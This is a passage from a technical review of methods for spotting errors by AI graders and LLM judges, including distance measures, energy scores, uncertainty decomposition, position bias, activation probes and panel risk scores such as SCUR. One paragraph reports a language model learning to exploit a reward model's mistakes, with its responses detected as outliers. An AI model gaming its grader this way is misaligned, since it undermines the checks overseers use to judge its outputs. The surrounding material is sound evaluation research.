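3. Sort the reference examples by their distance from z and take the k-th distance, r_k = ‖z − z_(k)‖.
4. Flag the input if r_k exceeds a cut-off.

After the scaling, only the direction of an embedding matters. The squared distance between two embeddings is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them.

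With k = 1, a single odd example in the reference set can make a strange input look familiar. A large k avoids this, but the distance no longer measures closeness. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 with 50,000 training images. In a reference set of 500, the same k would cover a tenth of the examples.

A developer can set the cut-off from the reference set alone, without examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for every reference example, sorts the results, and picks the value that leaves a chosen share above it. With 1,000 examples and a share of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th smallest distance. The 5% is the share of reference examples beyond the cut-off, not the grader's error rate. If the grader's errors are unrelated to distance, escalating 5% of the inputs catches about 5% of the errors. Guaranteeing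 a rate of agreement with experts also requires expert verdicts.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats every direction in the embedding alike. Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the reference set varies in each direction:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ is the average embedding of the reference set and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary along each axis and how the axes vary together.

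A two-number embedding might be centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 on the first axis, 0.25 on the second, and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4. The standard deviations on the two axes are 2 and 0.5, so the first point is one standard deviation from the centre and the second is four. Many researchers leave out the square root, which gives 1 and 16 and does not change the order.

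If the first axis reflected an answer's length and the second its formality, an unusually informal answer would look much stranger than an unusually long one because the reference answers hardly varied in formality. This would happen whether or not formality affects the grader's accuracy.

When the reference examples fall into known groups, such as topics, the usual method gives each group its own centre and measures the distance to the nearest one. It assumes that each group forms a bell-shaped cloud, but Sun and colleagues found that their image embeddings did not fit this assumption. The method also needs the inverse of Σ, which exists only if there are more examples than dimensions. 300 expert-judged answers are therefore too few for a 512-dimensional embedding, unless the developer shortens the embedding or simplifies Σ.

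Sun and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour distance with Mahalanobis distance on one image classifier, using cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar images. Averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images, the nearest-neighbour cut-off accepted 29% and the Mahalanobis cut-off 38%. The Mahalanobis results also varied more between sets, from 6% accepted in one to 84% in another.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, explain why it often fails on new inputs that resemble familiar ones. The squared distance is a sum over all directions in the embedding. New inputs may stand out in only some of these, and ordinary variation in the rest can drown out the difference. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the part that every group shares:

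relative distance = (squared distance to group k) − (squared distance to all the data together),

again taking the smallest value over the groups.

For example, suppose two equally large groups of familiar answers are centred at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each with a variance of 1 on both axes. The combined data then have a variance of 10 (1 + 3²) on the first axis and 1 on the second.

| Point | Squared distance to nearest group | Squared distance to all data | Relative distance |
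|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The plain version rates both points as equally unusual. The relative version flags only (0, 0), because that point lies in the gap between the groups, while (3, 3) differs from its group only on the axis that does not distinguish them.

With embeddings from BERT, a small language model, relative Mahalanobis distance recognised new kinds of request to a digital assistant with an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.755 for the plain version. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the familiar requests, both versions scored about 0.98, perhaps because fine-tuning removes the directions that weaken the plain version. But more training did not always help. In a genomics experiment by Ren and colleagues, a network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% late in training, while the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.66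 to 0.53.

### The energy score

Some novelty scores need no reference set. The energy score, which *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed for classifiers, uses only the raw scores L_c that a model gives to each class c before it converts them into probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(L_c(x)).

High class scores give a low energy, and low scores for every class give a high energy. Training tends to raise a class's score on inputs that resemble its training examples, so a low energy suggests a familiar input.

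A reward model gives each response one score, and the two responses in a comparison can replace the classes in the energy formula. If the responses score 2 and 1, the energy is −log(e² + e¹) ≈ −2.31. If they score −1 and −2, it is about 0.69. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the model gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability of being preferred in each, but the second comparison has higher energy, which marks it as less familiar.

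A weakness of this reading is that Bradley-Terry training constrains only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes the energy but not the loss. Two poor responses can also get low scores, and therefore a high energy, even if the reference set contains many responses like them.

### What the embedding counts as similar

Every distance depends on the embedding, and small choices about how to compute it can have large effects. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Mahalanobis distance could separate film reviews from newsgroup posts, using one language model fine-tuned to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The model produces a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers. The standard embedding, which uses one special token from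 the last layer, gave an AUROC of 0.905. Averaging all tokens over all layers gave more than 0.999.

Most of the improvement came from detecting changes of style. The table shows the AUROC for telling the new texts from the familiar ones.

| Familiar texts | New texts | Main difference | Standard embedding | Averaged embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Longer film reviews | Style and length | 0.699 | 0.976 |
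| Short film reviews | Product reviews | Style and subject | 0.755 | 0.823 |
| Five news topics | Other news topics | Meaning | 0.834 | 0.838 |
| Known assistant requests | Other assistant requests | Meaning | 0.976 | 0.979 |

A program that can tell whether a short review of a film is positive may well judge long reviews correctly too. Flagging every long review would then send many correct verdicts to an expert, so an embedding that is better at detecting novelty can be worse at detecting errors.

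A distance measure can miss a change of meaning if the wording stays close. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) used fine-tuned embeddings to detect requests that an assistant did not support, with an AUROC of 0.984. One of the requests they missed was to read a friend's text message. The assistant could send messages but not read them, and the request lay close to the examples of sending one.

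A developer also has to decide what text to embed. An embedding of the question alone stays the same even if a newer model writes answers differently. An embedding of the question, output and criterion together may mostly reflect the longest of them, so two different criteria applied to the same long answer could have nearly identical embeddings.

### Scoring only familiar sentences

An early method that applied the idea directly to grading was BLEU Neighbors. Ethayarajh and Sadigh (2020), in *BLEU Neighbors*, scored sentences by looking up similar ones that people had already rated, and gave no score when there were too few. The method works as follows:

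1. Compare the new sentence with every rated sentence, using a version of BLEU that measures overlap in sequences of two, three and four words.
2. Call a rated sentence a neighbour if the overlap is at least 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. If there are at least five neighbours, and they make up no more than 66% of the rated sentences, predict their average rating.
4. Otherwise, make no prediction.

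With 400 rated sentences, the method would give a score only if it found between 5 and 264 neighbours. The upper limit excludes sentences made of common phrases, which overlap with nearly everything.

Ethayarajh and Sadigh tested this on three sets of up to 400 sentences each. Twenty people had rated each sentence, and their average rating was the standard. The last three columns show rank correlations with that average.

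| Task | Coverage | BLEU Neighbors | Average annotator | Best annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual dialogue | 76% | 0.470 | 0.456 | 0.878 |
| Open-ended text | 41% | 0.575 | 0.472 | 0.861 |
| Summaries | 99% | 0.325 | 0.405 | 0.921 |

On dialogue and open-ended text, the method did slightly to moderately better than a typical annotator. It did worse on summaries, where quality depends on a source text that the method doesn't use. The comparison favours the method somewhat, because Ethayarajh and Sadigh chose the thresholds that gave the best correlations on these same datasets. The annotators also had to rate every sentence, while the method could leave some unscored. On dialogue, the sentences it scored were also easier for people, whose average squared error was 15.6% lower on them than on the whole set. The other two tasks showed no clear difference.

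Raising the minimum number of neighbours lowered coverage but improved the correlation until the minimum reached about 30 to 35. Beyond that the correlation fell, probably because sentences with so many neighbours consist largely of common phrases.

Other tests cast doubt on the number of neighbours as a warning sign. When the method scored open-ended text using rated sentences from the dialogue task, its correlation dropped from 0.575 to 0.206, and with rated summaries to 0.095. Ethayarajh and Sadigh report that coverage went up in these cases, when the method should have made fewer predictions.

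The coverage check failed in the same way on student essays. Essays on one topic were scored using rated essays from each of nine other topics in turn. The best choice of topic gave a correlation of 0.500 and the worst −0.128, yet coverage was 100% every time. The threshold had been set on single sentences, and almost any two essays share enough phrases to pass it. The upper limit on neighbours had also been removed for this test. A developer therefore has to reset the threshold for each type of text and check it on inputs that the reference set is known not to suit.

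BLEU Neighbors relies entirely on its rated sentences, so it fails on inputs they don't help it score. An LLM judge is also trained on a great deal of other data and may grade well far from the reference set. Distance should therefore be more useful for graders that rely mostly on the reference set, such as small scoring models and the fine-tuned judges that did badly on new kinds of input.

### Detecting a shift and detecting an error

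In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the energy score on a reward model that had learned from English examples to choose the better of two summaries. To create unfamiliar inputs, they translated the source texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept people's original preferences as the correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

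| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC for detecting translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points | n/a |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points | 0.63 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points | 0.73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points | 0.77 |

The energy score detected translated responses better than translated prompts, and translated responses also reduced the reward model's accuracy more. This is encouraging, but LeVine and colleagues did not test whether the score identified the model's mistakes.

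Based on the study's accuracy figures, even a perfect translation detector would be of little use for flagging errors. For English prompts, the model errs on 27.7% of comparisons between English responses and 34.3% of those between translated responses. In an even mix of the two, escalating every translated comparison would send half of all cases to an expert and catch 55% of the errors, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54. The energy score could do better if it also separated right from wrong verdicts within each language, but the study does not report whether it does.

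In a further experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses. As they changed more words, the model's accuracy fell before its confidence did, so it was most overconfident on moderately altered responses. On heavily altered ones its confidence had also dropped, and it was better calibrated than on the originals. A cut-off that catches only very unusual inputs would therefore miss the range where confidence is most misleading. The changes were artificial, though, and LeVine and colleagues note that the original preferences may no longer hold once most of the words are different.

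Distance can match error more closely when the representation reflects what the grader is supposed to judge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model whose compressed internal representation captures features relevant to human preferences. When a language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, its responses consistently became outliers in that representation. However, the Mahalanobis distance used to identify them was measured from the language model's own earlier responses rather than from expert-judged examples. The result also may not extend to ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, because responses that exploit a grader are a special case.

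### Why near inputs can be graded badly and far ones well

Distance can miss a detail that decides the verdict, because an embedding summarises the whole text. Changing a recommended drug dose from 5 mg to 50 mg barely moves an answer's embedding, but an expert would fail the changed answer. The wrong doses that HealthBench's rubrics often missed are errors of this type. If the developer computes the embedding from the full text, distance also cannot show that a program cut part of the text before the grader saw it, as happened in Im's customer-service study.

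A grader can also consistently misjudge a common kind of input. Adding more expert-judged bibliography entries to the reference set would have made such entries look more familiar, but it would not have corrected the judge that mishandled their entry types.

Inputs can lie far from the reference set for reasons that don't affect the verdict, such as a new subject or a different layout. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested automated graders of French essays on a separate collection and found that their performance improved slightly, while that of human raters fell. Part of the human decline arose because more people had rated each essay in the new collection, so each rater's own score counted for less in the final score and was less likely to match it. The study did not measure how far the new essays were from the old ones, but a developer who escalated them just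 because they came from a new source would have gained little.

### Novelty and the local error rate

Novelty measures how far an input is from its nearest reference examples. The developer also knows whether the grader was right about those examples, so they can calculate a local error rate, the share of them on which the grader and the experts differed.

A high error rate among an input's nearest judged examples and a large distance from them call for different responses. If the neighbours are close and the grader got half of them wrong, that is direct evidence that the grader is faulty on similar inputs. If the neighbours are far away, their error rate describes other kinds of input, so even a perfect record on them is little reassurance.

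Local error rates are hard to estimate. If the grader disagreed with experts on 3 of an input's 20 nearest neighbours, the estimated local error rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. If the overall error rate is 8%, the local rate could therefore be half the average or four times it. Even if the true error rate were 8% everywhere, chance alone would produce three or more disagreements in about one in five groups of 20.

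Using more neighbours narrows the interval. With 30 disagreements among 200 neighbours, it runs from about 10% to 21%. But in a reference set of 1,000, those neighbours are a fifth of all the examples, and the most distant of them may have little in common with the input.

The local error rate also helps only if nearby inputs tend to share errors. Embeddings did not predict where HealthBench's physicians disagreed, and they may do no better with a grader's mistakes. Before relying on the method, a developer can test this by computing the error rate among each reference example's neighbours, leaving out the example itself, and checking whether the rate is higher for examples that the grader got wrong.

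### A check that needs no expert labels

Embeddings can also reveal verdicts that are inconsistent with one another. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026), Ehara had two LLMs assign 10,004 English sentences to the six levels of CEFR, a European scale of language proficiency, and then embedded the sentences with a separate, much smaller model.

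The method takes the two difficulty levels the LLM assigns most often, averages the sentence embeddings at each level, and draws a line from the easier average to the harder one. If the embeddings reflect difficulty, harder sentences should lie further along this line. The method flags a sentence whose position doesn't fit its label, such as one labelled hard that lies among the easy ones. This measures how well a label fits the LLM's other labels, not how far the sentence is from expert-judged examples.

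Two experts had rated the sentences. Ehara tested how well the method predicted disagreement with each expert, and compared it with using the probability that the LLM gave to its own label. The table shows the AUROC.

| LLM | Expert | Embedding method | LLM's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | A | 0.606 | 0.561 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | B | 0.547 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-235B | A | 0.593 | 0.567 |
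| Qwen3-235B | B | 0.537 | 0.539 |

Both methods did only a little better than guessing. The embedding method was ahead for expert A and marginally behind for expert B. It did better at the top of its ranking. For GPT-OSS, the 20 most suspicious labels all differed from each expert's. That is useful to someone who can recheck only a few labels, but 20 sentences are 0.2% of the total. Disagreement was also common, probably affecting at least half of the sentences, partly because a difference of one level counted as disagreement.

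Ehara compared 11 embedding models on the same sentences, and the results above come from the one that performed best. When he calculated the direction from all the levels instead of the two most common, the AUROC for GPT-OSS and expert A fell to 0.424, worse than guessing. He says the method suits language difficulty, which text embeddings partly capture, but warns that it may not carry over to subjects such as mathematics.

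### Learning how much distance matters

A developer can use expert labels to estimate how much distance affects reliability, instead of assuming that distant inputs are unreliable. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) does this with a small statistical model. The model is meant to find items on which the judge can't reliably predict what people would say, without also selecting items on which people really disagree.

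The judge predicts how a pool of annotators would divide over the possible labels. Call this prediction q. Lail's model gives it a weight λ, the trust, measured in labels. A trust of 5 means that the prediction counts as much as five real annotations. In mathematical terms, the belief about the pool is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a set of proportions. If c holds the number of annotators who have chosen each label so far, and n is their total, updating the belief only takes addition:

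α = λq + c, and the new estimate is m = α / (λ + n).

Suppose the judge predicts 60%, 30% and 10% for three labels, and of five annotators, one chooses the first label, three choose the second and one chooses the third. With a trust of 5, α = (3, 1.5, 0.5) + (1, 3, 1) = (4, 4.5, 1.5), and the estimate becomes 40%, 45% and 15%. With a trust of 45, it would be 56%, 33% and 11%, much closer to the judge's prediction.

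The trust varies from item to item according to

log λ = β₀ + β·z,

where z contains features of the item. These are how much the judge's prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, its stated confidence, the number of labels the item already has, and the distance to labelled items in an embedding, along with how densely they surround it. The model chooses the coefficients β that make the existing labels most probable. If the judge's predictions tend to be worse on items far from the labelled ones, distance gets a negative coefficient. With a coefficient of −2, for example, an item that lies 0.5 further away gets e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 times the trust, so a trust of 20 would fall to about 7. If distance makes no difference, its coefficient should come out near zero.

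The model then divides its total uncertainty about the next label into two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I.

H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread, and p is the true division of the pool. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second, I, is the epistemic part.

The judge might predict an even split for each of two unlabeled yes-or-no items, with a trust of 2 on one and 20 on the other.

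| Trust | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 20 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 |

Total uncertainty depends only on the estimate m, so ranking by it cannot distinguish the items. The epistemic part is about eight times larger for the low-trust item, where the developer would learn more from an expert label.

### The dice test

Lail first tested the model on 500 three-sided dice that he created with different, exactly known biases. He gave the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, a description of each die. A quarter of the descriptions contained no information about the bias, and the rest contained weak, directional or strong information. The judge predicted the results of 100 rolls and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Lail used between 0 and 10 real rolls of each die as labels, and the die's entropy to represent disagreement among annotators. He measured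 the judge's error as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2.

| Estimated part | Rank correlation with true disagreement | Rank correlation with true error |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Epistemic | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate tracked its intended quantity and was nearly unrelated to the other. Total uncertainty also correlated fairly well with error (0.57), because this judge predicted an even split when it had no information. The test shows that the separation can work, but the model's familiarity feature was the amount of information in each description, not embedding distance, and a developer would not normally know that amount.

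The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its error:

| Information in the description | Average error of the judge | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

(Lail gives two different error values for the directional descriptions.) The judge's confidence was highest when it had no information, and low for predictions that were almost exactly right. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly higher error (rank correlation 0.22). Escalating the dice with the lowest confidence was no better than escalating dice at random.

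### The test on human disagreement

The other test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators had decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail showed the model between 0 and 10 labels per pair, drawn from half of that pair's annotations, and used the other half to measure error. The judge's predictions had an average error of 0.458, about three times the difference of 0.158 between two groups of 50 annotators labelling the same pair. Its stated confidence still averaged 90.3.

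Each escalation rule then selected 10% of the pairs (311) for further labels. The table shows the total error those labels removed.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Highest expected value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

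Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, a difference of 6.8 units (95% interval 1.7 to 11.9). Ranking by entropy did no better than choosing at random. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did almost as well as the full model, and the difference of 0.7 could easily be due to chance (interval −6.3 to 7.1).

Lail's planned main comparison was between the expected value of one more label and entropy. The expected value had an advantage of 4.5 units, but the interval ran from −2.2 to 9.4, so the result was inconclusive. Epistemic uncertainty had a larger advantage, but this was one of several exploratory comparisons and needs confirming on other data.

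Counting labels did so well because trust in the predictions barely varied. The sentence pairs were all short and similar, so the distance features could hardly distinguish them, and the model treated nearly every prediction as worth about five labels. The number of existing labels ranged from 0 to 10 by design, so it determined most of the ranking. The experiment therefore supports taking existing labels into account, but it doesn't properly test whether distance helps.

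Distance would matter more in everyday grading, where most outputs have no expert labels and so can't be ranked by how few they have. The total evidence about each unlabelled item equals the trust placed in the judge, which can vary only through features such as distance and stated confidence. In one of Lail's simulations, the judge's confidence carried no information and the quality of its predictions varied without warning. The model beat entropy by only 3.6 percentage points of the achievable error reduction. Adding a moderately informative familiarity signal from outside the judge raised the advantage to 23.5 points. The simulation assumes that such a signal exists, so it does not show that embedding distance would provide one.

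Lail argues that the decisive test needs items that vary in familiarity to the judge and have many human labels each, and that no public dataset offers both. A developer can run a smaller test on their own grader by asking experts to judge 100 inputs far from the reference set and 100 close to it. If the grader erred on 20% of the far inputs and 8% of the near ones, the difference would be 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 21.5. That would justify escalating far inputs more often, although the grader would still be correct on four in five of them.

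## Do a grader's confidence and disagreement among graders reveal its errors?

Distance from the reference set describes only the input, but a developer can also look for warning signs in the grader's behaviour, such as low confidence, a verdict that changes with the prompt, or disagreement with other graders. The developer can check for these signs without an expert verdict on the case, although some require expert labels during set-up.

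### Confidence

The simplest approach is to ask the grader to state its confidence. In Lail's dice test, stated confidence was highest where the grader had no information. *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wagner, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that also found language models overconfident.

Some models also output a probability for each possible verdict, such as 0.7 for "pass" and 0.3 for "fail". These probabilities can identify close calls, but a judge that consistently favours the wrong feature can give its wrong verdicts high probabilities. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested this in *Opening LLM Judges*, using the trick comparisons in LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. Ranking verdicts by the margin between the two probabilities separated reliable from unreliable ones worse than chance, with a score of 0.431.

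Wagner and colleagues test whether a verdict survives arguments for the alternatives:

1. The judge writes an assessment in favour of each possible verdict.
2. It then chooses a verdict after reading each assessment, and a program records the probability of every option.
3. The program averages each option's probability over all the assessments.
4. It labels the original verdict "low uncertainty" if that option is the only one whose average exceeds a threshold.

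Suppose a judge gives "pass" a probability of 0.95 after reading an argument for passing and 0.85 after reading an argument for failing. The average is 0.90, and the two probabilities are close, so the argument made little difference. If the second probability were 0.10, the average would be about 0.53, and the verdict would depend on which argument the judge had just read.

Across five datasets and three models, verdicts labelled low-uncertainty were more accurate than the rest. The team searched for the threshold that worked best, which probably inflates the results. The method also needs a lot of computation, with 5 assessments and 25 further calls for each verdict on a five-point scale.

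### Repeated runs and reordered answers

Repeating the same prompt reveals a judge's random variation but not its systematic errors, because a judge can repeat the same bias on almost every run. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on choosing the better of two answers. It measured how well each judge agreed with itself across runs, and its position bias, which is how far the share of wins for one display position departed from one half. Qwen 3 8B had a self-agreement of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, which means that one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a self-agreement of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

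Swapping the order of the answers exposes this kind of bias. Leaving ties aside, if a judge reverses its choice after the swap, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, whereas low confidence only suggests an error. A judge that reverses its choice on a share f of pairs can therefore have an accuracy of at most 1 − f/2 over both orders.

Swapping the order of the two answers may still leave most errors undetected. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B reversed 32% of its choices on LLMBar. Each reversed choice is wrong in one of the two orders, so reversals account for 16 percentage points of its total error rate of about 54%. On roughly 38% of pairs, then, it must have made the same mistake in both orders. The much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still reversed 14.7% of its choices.

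Reversals tend to be more common on harder material. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the median judge reversed 9% of choices on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed fewer choices on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers cancels position bias but leaves other biases in place. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that this averaging lowered the average accuracy of 50 judges on LLMBar's trick comparisons from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had partly masked the judges' preference for longer answers.

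### Reading a model's internal states

A judge's verdict can be wrong even when its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, contain the information needed to get it right. Mukherjee and Sitaram left the judges unchanged and trained probes, small classifiers that predict the human preference from these activations. On the trick comparisons, probes reached 84.6% accuracy, while the judges averaged 45.6%.

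Part of that gain came from an artefact of the benchmark, on which always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained information about quality that was missing from the verdicts.

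The probe's advantage depends on the task. A smaller probe beat the order-averaged verdict by 30 percentage points on the trick comparisons and 16 on RewardBench 2, but was slightly worse on two of the eight benchmarks. Its gain over the raw verdict tended to be larger on benchmarks where length alone better predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). On two other datasets, where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, reading the activations gave no advantage.

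A developer could flag cases where the probe's confidence is low or its prediction differs from the verdict. On LLMBar, the probe's confidence scored 0.39 higher than the verdict margin as a guide to which verdicts to trust. But the probe requires human labels for training and access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. Probes trained on other judges raised a new judge's agreement with people by only 8 points on LLMBar, and slightly lowered it on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

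### Why panels fail together

If a question has a single correct answer, disagreement within a panel means at least one grader is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose three graders are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8% of questions. If they are always wrong on the same questions, all three are wrong on 20%, and the panel never disagrees.

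Real panels fall between these extremes. Yang and colleagues ran each judge several times on LLMBar, with some randomness in its output, and found that the correlation between the runs' errors was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. Different models share fewer mistakes, and Hossain and colleagues' ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The table applies the beta-binomial model that Yang and colleagues used to three graders with 20% error rates.

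| Correlation between errors | All three wrong | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.21 | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| 0.70 | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| 0.95 | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.95, a unanimous verdict is wrong nearly as often as a single grader's, so unanimity provides almost no reassurance. The beta-binomial model fits real panels well. On LLMBar, its predictions of a panel's accuracy were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independence. Panels of different AI models also did worse than independence would predict.

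*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) suggests several reasons why different models share mistakes, including overlapping training data, similar training on human preferences and shared stylistic habits. The prompt is another likely cause. If it omits a fact that experts have, such as the source code in the reverse-engineering study, every grader lacks that fact.

### SCUR: a risk score for panel verdicts

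Ba and colleagues try to find wrong verdicts even when a panel agrees. Their method, Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR), applies to panels that choose between two answers, A and B. It uses the probability each judge gives to A, both in the original prompt and, where available, after changes such as swapping the answers or tightening the rubric. SCUR then models these probabilities as

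logit(p_ijc) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + ε_ijc,

where p_ijc is the probability that judge j gives to answer A on item i under condition c, and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The other terms are:

- q_i, the panel's shared preference for A on this item;
- a_j, how strongly judge j follows that shared preference;
- b_j, judge j's general leaning towards A;
- δ_c, the effect of condition c on all judges;
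- κ_jc, the extra effect of condition c on judge j;
- ε_ijc, leftover variation.

For example, with q = 1, a = 1.2 and b = 0.3, the logit in the original condition is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. If swapping the answers has a shared effect of −0.4, the probability falls to 0.75. An extra effect of −0.6 on this judge lowers it further, to 0.62.

Ba and colleagues fit the model on half of the items, without using the correct verdicts. On new items, they predict each judge's probability from the other judges' responses, so a judge cannot confirm its own answer. SCUR then calculates three signals.

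**Preference uncertainty** is the entropy of the average predicted probability. It is highest when the average is 0.5.

**Cross-entropy** compares the probability p that a judge actually gave with the prediction p̂ from the rest of the panel:

−[p log p̂ + (1 − p) log(1 − p̂)],

averaged over judges. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 and the others imply 0.90, the value is 0.22. If they imply 0.20, it is 1.54.

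**Perturbation sensitivity** is how much, on average, the changed conditions would move the predicted probabilities. SCUR calculates it separately for the shared and judge-specific effects.

Each signal becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1 by comparison with a separate set of unlabelled items. For sensitivity, SCUR keeps the higher of the two percentiles. The final score is

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3),

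where the subscripts stand for uncertainty, cross-entropy and sensitivity. One extreme signal can therefore produce a high score by itself. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose A but people had preferred B. The percentiles were 0.652, 0.482 and almost exactly 1, which average 0.71, but SCUR was 0.967.

The sensitivity signal reflects flipped verdicts only indirectly. The model assumes that swapping answers has the same effect on every item's logit, so an item's sensitivity depends on its estimated preference q. Flipped verdicts affect sensitivity by pulling q towards zero.

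### How well SCUR finds errors

Ba and colleagues tested whether SCUR ranks wrong majority verdicts above correct ones. They compared it with four other measures: the entropy of the panel's average probability, the entropy of its votes, the entropy from Dawid-Skene (an older model for combining votes), and the judges' average uncertainty. The table compares SCUR with whichever of the four had the highest AUROC, and the last two columns show the panel's error rate.

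| Benchmark | Source of correct verdicts | AUROC, SCUR | AUROC, best competitor | Error, all items | Error, lowest-risk half by SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human preferences | 0.696 | 0.674 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | Benchmark labels | 0.732 | 0.728 | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | Answer key | 0.794 | 0.787 | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | Expert preferences | 0.654 | 0.640 | 37.1% | 23.8% |
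| LLMEval² | Preference labels | 0.632 | 0.603 | 21.0% | 16.0% |

SCUR came first every time, but usually by a small margin. On Chatbot Arena, a developer who escalated the riskier half of the items would catch about 72% of the panel's errors with SCUR and 68% with the best competitor. Nearly one in five of the accepted verdicts would still differ from people's preferences.

Most of these results do not concern expert judgement. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and HaluEval tests whether judges can spot fabricated content. LLMBar is the only benchmark the paper describes as having expert preferences, and each trial tested just 83 of its items. SCUR's AUROC advantage on LLMBar was 0.014, smaller than the 0.042 standard deviation of its AUROC across trials.

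SCUR's more distinctive result is on items where the judges agreed. Among items with exactly the same votes from the same judges, its average AUROC was 0.693, against 0.621 for the best competitor. SCUR can separate these items, which counting votes cannot do, because it uses the probabilities behind the votes. For example, a judge votes for A whether it gives A a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

However, all three signals stay low if every judge confidently makes the same mistake under every ordering and wording. Ba and colleagues therefore warn that a low score does not guarantee correctness. The score is also based on percentiles, so it can rank verdicts but does not show what share of them is wrong.

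On LLMBar, SCUR needed 30 judgements per item, from five judges under six conditions. It also needs verdict probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study do not expose.

### Inconsistent preferences and wide prediction sets

A judge's choices can also form a cycle, in which it ranks summary A above B, B above C and C above A. At least one of these choices must conflict with any consistent expert ranking. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for such cycles in four judges' comparisons of eight summaries for each of 30 SummEval documents.

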